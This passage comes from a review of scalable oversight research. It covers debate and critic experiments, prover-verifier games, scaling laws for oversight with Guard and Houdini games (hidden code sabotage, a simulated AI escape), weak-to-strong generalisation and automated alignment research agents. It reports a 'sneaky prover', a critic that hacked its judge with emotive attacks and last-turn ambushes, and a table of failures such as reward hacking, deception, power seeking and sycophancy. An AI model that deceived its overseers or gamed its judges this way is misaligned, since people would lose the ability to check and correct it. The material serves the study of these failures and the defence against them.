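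Overseers of AI research usually have a different problem. They can open all the files but lack the skill to interpret them. In experiments closer to this situation, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*When does debate help a weak judge?*, 2026) had a strong model solve problems in logic, mathematics and programming. A copy of the model, acting as critic, then chose whether to agree with the solution and explained why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares this with consultancy, in which the strong model defends its own solution.

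| Task | Debater / judge | Judge's accuracy gain from debate, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) |
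| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) |

Debate clearly helped in five of the eight comparisons, mostly by leading the judge to reject more wrong solutions. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge could check the critic's reasoning. The weakest judges summarised the arguments without checking them, or made arithmetic mistakes when they tried.

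Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was largely accepting the critic's verdict without scrutiny. Letting the debaters reply to each other added little. This reliance on the critic differs greatly from the debate about question 41, in which the judge settles the last step independently.

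A commenter also objected that this is a grader with extra scaffolding and not really debate, because nothing requires the critic to oppose the solution. Elasky and colleagues accept that their critic isn't adversarial. Their results are better evidence for AI critique than for the claim that competition exposes lies. All the problems also had answers that were easy to score.

### Training models to give answers people can check

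In these experiments, the judge gets help with answers that a model has already produced. Developers can also train the model to make its answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They found that training a model only to get the right answer can make its written solutions harder to follow.

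They therefore trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that it accepted. They repeated these steps so that the verifier learned from the sneaky prover's solutions. As training went on, people working under a time limit became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, even though the reward came from a small model rather than from people. But they became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's solutions. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a drop the researchers call a "legibility tax".

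Later experiments train with a critic instead of the sneaky prover. In the 2026 research update *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, one copy of a Qwen model proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, another copy criticised them, and a weaker Llama model decided the winner. Reinforcement learning trained both copies to win. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose more than under consultancy but less than when researchers used the correct answers as the reward.

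The judge's verdicts got worse in the longer version of the debate. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. Sometimes the critic called a solution correct at first and attacked it only in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer still improved, apparently because better solutions were more likely to be accepted even with a hostile critic.

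A method that works for training a system can therefore be a poor way to decide whether to rely on its work. Debate produced a better problem-solver here, but anyone who used the same judge to decide which solutions to trust would have rejected many good ones. The result comes from a single run of each method, and the researchers had put more effort into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

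Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* separates the effect of having a critic from the effect of making the critic stronger. The team didn't train any models. It generated 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, and imitated training by selecting the ones that scored best with a weak judge. If $J(a,c)$ is the judge's score for solution $a$ after reading critique $c$, perfect play would pick the solution that does best against its most damaging critique:

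$$\max_a\ \min_c\ J(a,c).$$

Without a critic, selecting the programs the judge scored highest made the selected programs less likely to be correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the critiques most damaging to each solution gave no clear further improvement, and adding a reply from the proposer helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on proofs in Lean. In follow-up work, Jacob Pfau, who works on scalable oversight at the research organisation Resolution, found that most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques. Searching for the single most damaging critique added very little, except on programming problems where the proposer could reply.

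Most of the benefit in these tests came from having one or more critics, although in the theory of debate it should come from competition. Arcadia Alignment warns that stronger optimisation or harder problems might change this. It also used only 28 problems, too few to detect a small benefit from competition.

### Rating the overseer against the system

Each of these experiments fixes the difference in ability between system and judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model how the chance of successful oversight changes as the difference grows. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch something, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Every model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, on the Elo scale used in chess. A Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ with probability

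$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

The Guard has a 50% chance if the ratings are equal, 9% if the Houdini is 400 points ahead, and 76% if the Guard is 200 points ahead.

A model's rating in a particular game, $E_d$, depends on its general ability $g$, which Engels and colleagues measure by how often people prefer its replies to other chatbots' replies:

$$E_d(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

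A model with general ability below $g_1$ is too weak to play properly, and one above $g_2$ already plays as well as the game allows. Between these thresholds, each point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points to the model's rating, and $\alpha$ differs between games and between the two roles.

The team fitted this model to four games, then estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a system whose general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's. In this estimate, oversight can happen in stages, with a trusted system checking a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next Guard. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

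| Game | The Guard's task | As general ability rises | Chance of success at 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated company | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

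The debate figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. None of the four figures would justify trusting a system that much stronger than its overseer. The games are simple, though, and researchers had told the models to deceive. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their sabotaged programs worked, not because they hid the sabotage better.

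Ratings differ by task, so a difference in general ability between an uneven research system and its reviewer doesn't determine the outcome. Suppose the system's rating for getting a flaw in code past the reviewer is 400 points above the reviewer's rating for finding one, but the reviewer is 200 points ahead at spotting a badly chosen research question. The reviewer then catches 9% of the flaws in code and 76% of the bad questions. Using the average difference, 100 points in the system's favour, would give 36% for both.

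Whether this profile is dangerous depends on why the system makes mistakes. A system that deliberately deceives the reviewer will do so in the code, where it succeeds 91% of the time. A system that is weak at choosing research questions will make most of its mistakes in that choice, which the reviewer judges best. If developers train that system on the reviewer's approval, a larger share of its remaining mistakes will be in the code. AI critics would therefore be most useful for checking the code, and the reviewer's time would be better spent on the research questions.

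### When the last question is still a matter of judgement

In the debate about honesty, the last question had a definite answer. Bowkis and colleagues object that many research questions don't break down into questions like that. Existing protocols assume that one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly, but experts will still disagree about some of the small questions in alignment research. Their example is how much researchers can learn about whether the next model is scheming from an experiment on a model organism, which is a model deliberately given some flaw.

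Alice and Bob avoided such a question by agreeing on a definition at the start. Researchers might reasonably disagree about whether a model that declines a question it can answer is dishonest or only unhelpful, or about how much 100 quiz questions reveal about a model's honesty with millions of users. Asking question 41 another thousand times wouldn't settle either dispute. Irving and colleagues raised a related concern in 2018, that sophisticated arguments may depend on concepts that the judge can't understand and that nobody can reduce to mechanical steps.

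Decomposition still helps if each small question is easier to judge correctly than the whole. In the invented project, the hurried reviewers' majority vote would nearly always favour the worse write-up. Suppose a debate settles the arithmetic, so that reviewers only have to judge what counts as honest, and each is now right 65% of the time. A majority of 11 would then be right about 85% of the time. Once decomposition makes each reviewer right more often than wrong, adding reviewers makes the majority more accurate, when it would otherwise have made it less accurate.

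It also shows people where they disagree. Two experts who reject each other's conclusions about a method may find that they accept the same measurements and differ only in how they define honesty. They can then report the result under both definitions, or choose the definition that suits their decision.

Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often the pieces of alignment research are easier to judge than the whole. They also point out that existing protocols have no good way to recombine uncertain answers that share assumptions. They suggest testing new protocols on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, as in a sandwiching experiment. Such tests can show whether decomposition helps non-experts agree with experts, but not whether it helps with questions on which experts disagree, because nobody has an answer key for those.

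## Weak-to-strong generalisation: learning from a weaker supervisor

Scalable oversight methods try to improve the judgements people give a model in training. Researchers in another line of work leave those judgements as they are and study whether a strong model can learn more from them than the people who made them knew. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels performs better than that supervisor. A label is the supervisor's answer for one training example, such as "correct" or "incorrect" for a piece of code.

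### Why imperfect labels can draw out the right concept

A model can outperform its only supervisor if it already understands the concept the supervisor is trying to teach. For example, a model that can write complicated programs probably also has some grasp of whether a program does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor's labels only need to show the model that its task is to judge correctness, without teaching it what correct code is.

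Whether a strong model can outperform its weaker supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 programs and gets 300 wrong. If the mistakes are random, nothing about a program predicts them, and the best guess at any label is still the right answer. A strong model that can recognise correct code could come close to 100% accuracy after training on labels that are only 70% accurate. But suppose the 300 mistakes are all correct programs without comments, which the supervisor marked as incorrect. Then "correct and commented" predicts the labels better than "correct", and the strong model may well learn to reject correct programs that lack comments.

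The reviewers who preferred write-up A in the hypothetical project on false answers also made systematic mistakes. To do better than them, a model trained on their labels would have to learn the concept "good research", even though "a large number and no complications" fits those labels better.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model, which let them run the experiment quickly and without people. They worked at OpenAI, on the team that planned to build an automated alignment researcher. Their procedure has three steps:

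1. Train the small model on correct labels for one part of the data, then have it label another part.
2. Train a strong model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Train a second copy of the strong model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, the best the researchers expect from that model.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the student closes:

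$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its errors, has a PGR of 0, as the research group EleutherAI points out, even though it has done exactly what its training rewarded.

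PGR measures relative progress, so a student with a high PGR can still make many errors. With the same supervisor and ceiling, a student with a PGR of 0.8 scores 84% and gets 16% of the examples wrong.

### What the original experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three groups of tasks. The largest model had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. In the "plain" condition, the student simply trained on the weak labels.

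| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, turned into two-choice questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles: predict the best move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
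| Reward modelling: predict which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the replies, without the preferences |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, although the training did not guarantee this. But the result for reward modelling is the most relevant to overseeing research, because developers use reward models to turn human judgements into a training signal. A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.1 means that if the supervisor were 10 points below the ceiling, the student would score 1 point above the supervisor. The extra training on the replies raised PGR by only 0.1 to 0.2.

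The "correct" labels for reward modelling were also people's preferences. A student with a PGR of 1 would predict those preferences as well as the strong model can, including any preference for write-ups like A. The experiment therefore tested whether a small model could replace human raters, but not whether the raters were right.

The method that helped on the language benchmarks adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Let $f(x)$ be the probability the student gives to the answer "yes" on example $x$, $f_w(x)$ the weak supervisor's probability, and $\hat f(x)$ the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

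$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. This is equivalent to training the student towards a mixture of the two answers. Suppose the supervisor is 90% sure of "yes" and the student leans towards "no". With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value that Burns and colleagues used for their largest students, the target is $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.225$, so training strengthens the student's "no".

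With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this change raised the median PGR on the benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. GPT-4 could perform close to the level of GPT-3.5 when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. When student and supervisor were close in size, the change made results slightly worse. The researchers also set the rounding so that half of each batch became "yes", which relied on knowing that "yes" and "no" were equally common. When overseeing a research system, nobody knows in advance what share of its conclusions are sound.

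When training goes through intermediate models, the smallest model labels data for a somewhat larger one, which then labels data for the next. This resembles Leike's proposal that each automated researcher should align its own next version. The method improved results on chess, where supervising a much larger model directly had worked badly, but it helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all on reward modelling.

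### Two ways in which the experiments may be too easy

Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from human text. A superhuman model trained on human labels could therefore learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a better one. The students in these experiments had no comparable training in imitating small language models. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did.

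Burns and colleagues made imitation easy by adding to every question a sentence stating the weak model's answer. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) on the benchmarks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the added confidence term. The students were as capable as before, so the earlier results had depended on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy.

The other difference is that GPT-4's training text contained a great deal of work by people who could do the benchmark tasks well. It probably also contained simple science questions much like those in one benchmark. No such text exists for research beyond human ability. A superhuman model might have learned to do such research by trial and error, and that ability might be harder to draw out with labels.

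A small experiment with images suggests that weak-to-strong generalisation doesn't require the student to have seen labelled examples beforehand. The student first learned from unlabelled photographs, then trained on labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier, that were 56.6% accurate. It reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. However, the categories were ordinary objects that people can name.

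### A bound on how much the student gains

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions the student improves by at least as much as it disagrees with its supervisor. Their main theorem covers tasks where the answer is a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. Write $f^*$ for the correct function, $f_w$ for the weak model's, and $f_{sw}$ for the function the strong model learns from the weak model's answers. Let $d(f,g)$ be the average squared difference between two functions. Then

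$$d(f_{sw}, f^*) \;\le\; d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_{sw}, f_w).$$

The last term is the "misfit", the error that remains after the strong model has fitted the weak labels as closely as it can. If the weak model's squared error is 10 and the misfit is 6, the strong model's squared error is at most 4.

The theorem makes no assumption about how the weak model goes wrong, but it makes three about the strong one:

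- The functions it can learn form a convex set, so a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only the model's last linear layer.
- The correct function is in that set.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the weak model's answers, averaged over all the data.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The student is the point in the convex set nearest to the weak model. The lines from the student to the correct function and to the weak model meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance between the correct function and the weak model is at least the sum of their squared distances to the student.

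The gain comes from the supervisor's errors that the student can't represent. Suppose the functions the student can learn form a plane, and the supervisor's squared error of 10 consists of 4 from errors within the plane and 6 from errors perpendicular to it. The student copies the errors within the plane but can't represent the perpendicular ones, so its squared error is 4. A student flexible enough to represent all its supervisor's errors would have a misfit of zero and gain nothing, which agrees with the experiment in which the supervisor's answer appeared in the question.

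On artificial data, the measured gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. The gain also followed the misfit on three datasets of molecular properties, but for two of them the weak model's error minus the misfit was sometimes negative. A squared error can't be negative, so the theorem's conditions held only approximately there. Charikar and colleagues prove a weaker version for such cases, with extra terms that shrink as the strong model improves and the amount of data grows. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, which includes the yes-or-no judgements that overseers often make, and partly relaxes the convexity requirement.

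The misfit is attractive because an overseer can measure it without knowing the correct answers. But to interpret it as a gain, the overseer has to know that the student can represent the correct function.

### When the student fails to outgrow its supervisor

A student that trains for too long begins to learn its supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, Burns and colleagues saw its accuracy on reward modelling rise and then fall within the first pass through the data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have given a PGR about 0.1 higher than stopping when the student agreed most with the weak labels. Finding the best moment requires correct labels, which the overseer of a superhuman system wouldn't have.

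Later theory reaches similar conclusions. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse small image-processing networks and find that with plentiful data, the student corrects its supervisor's labels early in training and can get worse afterwards. With scarce data, the student memorises its examples, and the amount of data determines whether that is harmful. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend on the supervisor's accuracy on new data and on its calibration. Calibration is how well the supervisor's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a supervisor that is confidently wrong is worse than its accuracy suggests.

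More weak labels don't necessarily help, because they can all share the same mistakes. In the statistical framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on weak labels doesn't converge to the correct function, however much data there is.

The form of the task matters too. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) trained students on weaker models' solutions to mathematics problems. When the solutions gave only an answer, without reasoning, the students ended up worse than their teachers. Apparently the stronger model could recognise and build on the written steps. This gives overseers a reason to record why a piece of research is good or bad as well as the verdict.

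The student must also have the relevant ability before training. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that one of the Claude agents' methods for weak-to-strong training succeeded on mathematics but failed on code. The method relied heavily on the strong model's answers from before training, which were much worse on code.

Most experiments use short questions with two possible answers, which are very unlike a research project. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang et al., 2025) trains strong models on the sequences of actions that weaker models took in interactive environments, including failed attempts. A failed attempt shows the strong model what to avoid, even when the weaker model never succeeded. These tasks are closer to a research agent's work, although somebody still has to determine which attempts failed.

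### When the supervisor is better at part of the work

In the standard experiment, the supervisor is a smaller model that performs below the student's ceiling on the task. Human overseers of a research system with uneven abilities are worse than it at some tasks and better at others, and performance gap recovered (PGR) is not a valid measure of success on the tasks where they are better.

Suppose a reviewer trains a system on two tasks, with these invented scores:

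| Task | Reviewer | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in code | 60% | 75% | 90% | 0.5 |
| Spotting a badly chosen research question | 80% | 68% | 70% | 1.2 |

On research questions, the student scores 12 points below the reviewer and also falls short of its own ceiling. But its PGR is above 1, which looks better than perfect, because the numerator and denominator are both negative. A student that learned to match the reviewer would perform better but have a PGR of 0. The average PGR across the two tasks is 0.85, which looks excellent.

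PGR is also unreliable when the reviewer's score is close to the ceiling. With a reviewer at 79% and a ceiling of 80%, a student that scores 81% has a PGR of 2, and one that scores 77% has a PGR of −2. On a test of 100 questions, the difference between those students could easily be due to chance. For an uneven system, the raw scores on each task are more informative.

Charikar and colleagues found the same reversal in their theory when they swapped the roles of their networks. With the better model as supervisor, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost rather than how much it gained. Size alone doesn't determine which network should supervise. When the networks had very little data for their initial training, the larger one was the worse model even without a swap, because the simpler one had learned a better representation of the data.

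If the student disagrees with a fifth of the reviewer's labels, the reviewer can't tell from that number whether the student has corrected the reviewer's mistakes or made its own. Adding a training term that rewards the student's confidence can also reinforce the student's mistakes. If the reviewer correctly calls a research question bad and the student thinks it is good, the term strengthens the student's error. A training method for an uneven system would have to let the student overrule the reviewer on code and make it follow the reviewer on research questions.

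*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether a strong model knows the answer to a question, so that developers can use the weak labels selectively. The classifier worked to some extent on subjects it had not trained on, including mathematics after training only on science questions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) addresses cases where the new data differ from the training data. It uses several weak models and tries to identify which of their labels are reliable. A research organisation similarly has to choose between reviewers with different specialisms.

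### Carrying training over from work people can check

Developers could also train the system using only labels they trust, from work that people can judge well, and hope that what it learns carries over to work people can't judge. The most studied version of this is easy-to-hard transfer, where researchers train a system on easy examples with correct labels and test it on hard ones.

Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings on the Elo scale. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1,300. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to ratings of about 1,500. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did no better than before the training, or slightly worse. An overseer who tested the model only a little beyond the training range would have overestimated its performance on the hardest puzzles.

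Results since then conflict. Some studies from 2024 found that training on easy examples prepared models for hard ones almost as well as training on hard examples did. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) rated difficulty by how models perform, and found that training on only easy or only hard examples did not generalise well across the full range of difficulty. A puzzle that people find easy may be hard for a model, so human and model ratings can disagree. The human rating is the relevant one for oversight because it determines which labels developers can trust.

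*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from reinforcement learning on competition mathematics with five levels of difficulty. It trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards, on either all five levels or only the easiest three.

| Test problems | Trained on levels 1–5 | Trained on levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | 24.9% | 29.0% |
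| Level 5 | 12.5% | 14.9% |

The hard problems seem to have hindered training, because a small model almost never solves them and so rarely receives a reward to learn from. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about transfer to superhuman work. It shows only that hard examples did not help this model, and the model still failed about 85% of the hardest problems.

These experiments also vary difficulty within one subject. Overseeing an uneven system may require training that carries over from one subject to another, for example from choosing research questions, where people can supply good labels, to judging whether a very large codebase is sound.

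### Training proxies and true tasks

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which is the work developers want done, from the training proxy, which is a related, easier-to-supervise task that developers use for training. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Developers can score the predictions automatically, and a system that predicts the results well may have learned what makes models honest or dishonest.

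It may also have learned only how models behave in those tests. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the system learns about flawed tests rather than about honesty. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the proxy is no better than the evaluations it comes from.

Some people expect training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to also improve performance on uncheckable ones. For example, models already write well, even though no program can verify good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing reliably without being able to specify what makes it good, so training on human feedback or the model's own critiques better explains this success. That explanation doesn't extend to tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong.

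Developers train on a proxy because they can't grade the true task, but they would have to grade it to find out whether the training worked.

Suppose the research system in the invented project is trained to predict how many false answers a chat model will give after various kinds of training, and an answer key scores its predictions. The true task is to write up a project so that the team can decide whether to use the method. If the training carries over, the system will produce write-ups like B. If it doesn't, the system may produce ones like A. Hurried reviewers would usually prefer A, so anyone who used their preferences to measure the transfer would conclude that successful training had failed. PGR can't measure the transfer either, because the supervisor's score, the student's score and the ceiling can't be calculated without correct answers.

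Bowkis and colleagues suggest two solutions. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict, from the proxy and the training process, how a system will do on the true task. Researchers are still far from this. Burns and colleagues left open the question of why their results were good on language benchmarks but poor on reward modelling. Researchers can use the misfit theorem to make a prediction, but only if they already know that the student can represent the correct function.

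The other is to get better at grading the true task, for example with debate. Developers who could do this might train on the improved grades directly, but a proxy could still save them a great deal of effort, because training takes many thousands of judgements, whereas 200 carefully graded examples are enough to estimate how often a trained system is right. If the system is right 85% of the time, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. That margin covers only sampling error, and a shared bias that misleads the graders on one example in ten could put the estimate off by a further 10 points.

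Researchers can test both approaches on problems whose answers they know. Bowkis and colleagues propose comparing different proxies on research projects that finished after a model's training cutoff, so that the conclusions can't be in its training data. Developers would train the model on a proxy, have it work on a finished project's questions, and compare its judgements with the project's findings. This comparison is only as reliable as the field's conclusions, so in 1880 it would have counted doubt about the luminiferous aether as an error.

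## Automated researchers on problems with a measurable score

Developers avoid much of the difficulty of grading research when they give a system problems whose results a program can score. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and experts rejected both of the agents' papers. Other researchers gave the same model the narrower job of raising a score that a separate program calculated, and it succeeded on ten different problems. The score makes up for some of the judgement the agents lack. An agent that is bad at noticing when an approach is failing can still see that its last attempt scored lower than another agent's.

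### Choosing a number to improve

Wen and colleagues call a research problem outcome-gradable if a program can score how well an attempt succeeded. They say that most of today's alignment research is not outcome-gradable.

The invented project on false answers becomes outcome-gradable once somebody chooses a score to improve, but choosing a good one is hard. If the score is the number of false answers to 100 questions, a chat model that always replies "I don't know" does perfectly. Another option is the share of attempted answers that are false. The training lowered this only from 33% to 29%, which describes the result more fairly than "40% fewer false answers". But a model could still do perfectly by answering one easy question and declining the other 99. A usable score would also have to reward right answers, and the test questions would have to be new to the agents.

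Once people have settled all this, agents can try hundreds of methods before anyone reads a write-up. If people settle it badly, the agents may find methods that are very effective at making the model reticent.

The most detailed evidence on how research agents handle problems with a measurable score comes from two studies connected with the Anthropic Fellows Program.

### Nine agents and a weak supervisor

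In the first study, published in April 2026, nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong generalisation. Their score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means the strong model does as well as it would with correct labels.

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Both are small enough that a training run takes less than two hours. In the main task, the strong model had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Some test questions came from the same datasets as the training data, and the rest came from two other datasets.

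Each agent worked on its own isolated computer, shared findings and code with the others, and sent its predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR score. Anthropic reports that the researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. A fixed workflow also hurt their results, because it led the agents to start full training runs before they had tested an idea with little compute.

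Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. But the $18,000 spent on the agents would pay for 120 hours of human work at $150 an hour, the rate the second study paid its human researchers. On these assumptions, the agents made much more progress for a similar amount of money.

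### One discovered method, step by step

Wen and colleagues call one of the agents' methods "EM posterior". It uses the strong model's own opinion to work out which of the weak supervisor's labels are probably wrong, and it reached a PGR of 0.78. The agent's program follows these steps:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
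2. Note how confident the weak supervisor is, whether the two models agree, and how much the strong model's opinion changes with the wording.
3. Use these clues to estimate how often the supervisor is wrong about each kind of comparison. This takes no correct answers, because the program looks for the error rates that best explain the supervisor's labels.
4. Combine the supervisor's label with the strong model's opinion to get a new probability that the first reply is better.
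5. Train the strong model on these probabilities, then use its improved opinions to repeat the estimate. The program does this twice.

Step 4 uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the supervisor prefers reply B and is right about 70% of such comparisons, but the strong model thinks there is an 80% chance that A is better. The new probability for A is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63,$$

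so the corrected label favours A. If the strong model had given A only a 52% chance, the result would have been 0.32. That is almost the same as the 0.30 that follows from the supervisor's label alone, so the method would have changed very little.

### Other tasks and a production model

The researchers next applied two of the agents' methods to the new tasks of judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still twice the best human-tuned result. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse than its supervisor on code.

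These figures are better evidence about the methods than the 0.97 is. The agents could submit unlimited predictions on the main task, so they were using the test to choose between methods. Some of the 0.97 may come from fitting that particular test.

Wen and colleagues also tried the EM posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained production model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, as in the 52% example. The researchers suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, because they tried only one simple way of asking.

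The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says in its headline that the results "vanished in production". That is a fair warning about the method tested, though the trial was too noisy to distinguish a small gain from none. The trial also provides no evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Anthropic's summary describes the production trial as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the full write-up identifies the tested method as the one that scored 0.78.

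### Ten alignment failures

A method for training one small model on one dataset is of limited use to a developer. The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), is closer to a developer's everyday work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small models, one kind at a time.

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, and trained an openly available model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. They then shared the score with the other agents and began again. They were not allowed to train the model on text written by Claude or any larger model, so a method couldn't succeed just by copying a better-behaved model.

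Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For benchmark $b$, let $s_b$ be the trained model's score and $s^0_b$ the untrained model's, with 1 as the best possible score. The share of the gap closed on that benchmark, and the overall score $S$ on $n$ benchmarks, are

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s^0_b}{1 - s^0_b}, \qquad S = \left(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n\right)^{1/n}.$$

$S$ is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, so uneven progress lowers it. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. If a method brings no improvement on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

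Chen and colleagues report these results for the best method on each failure:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
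| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

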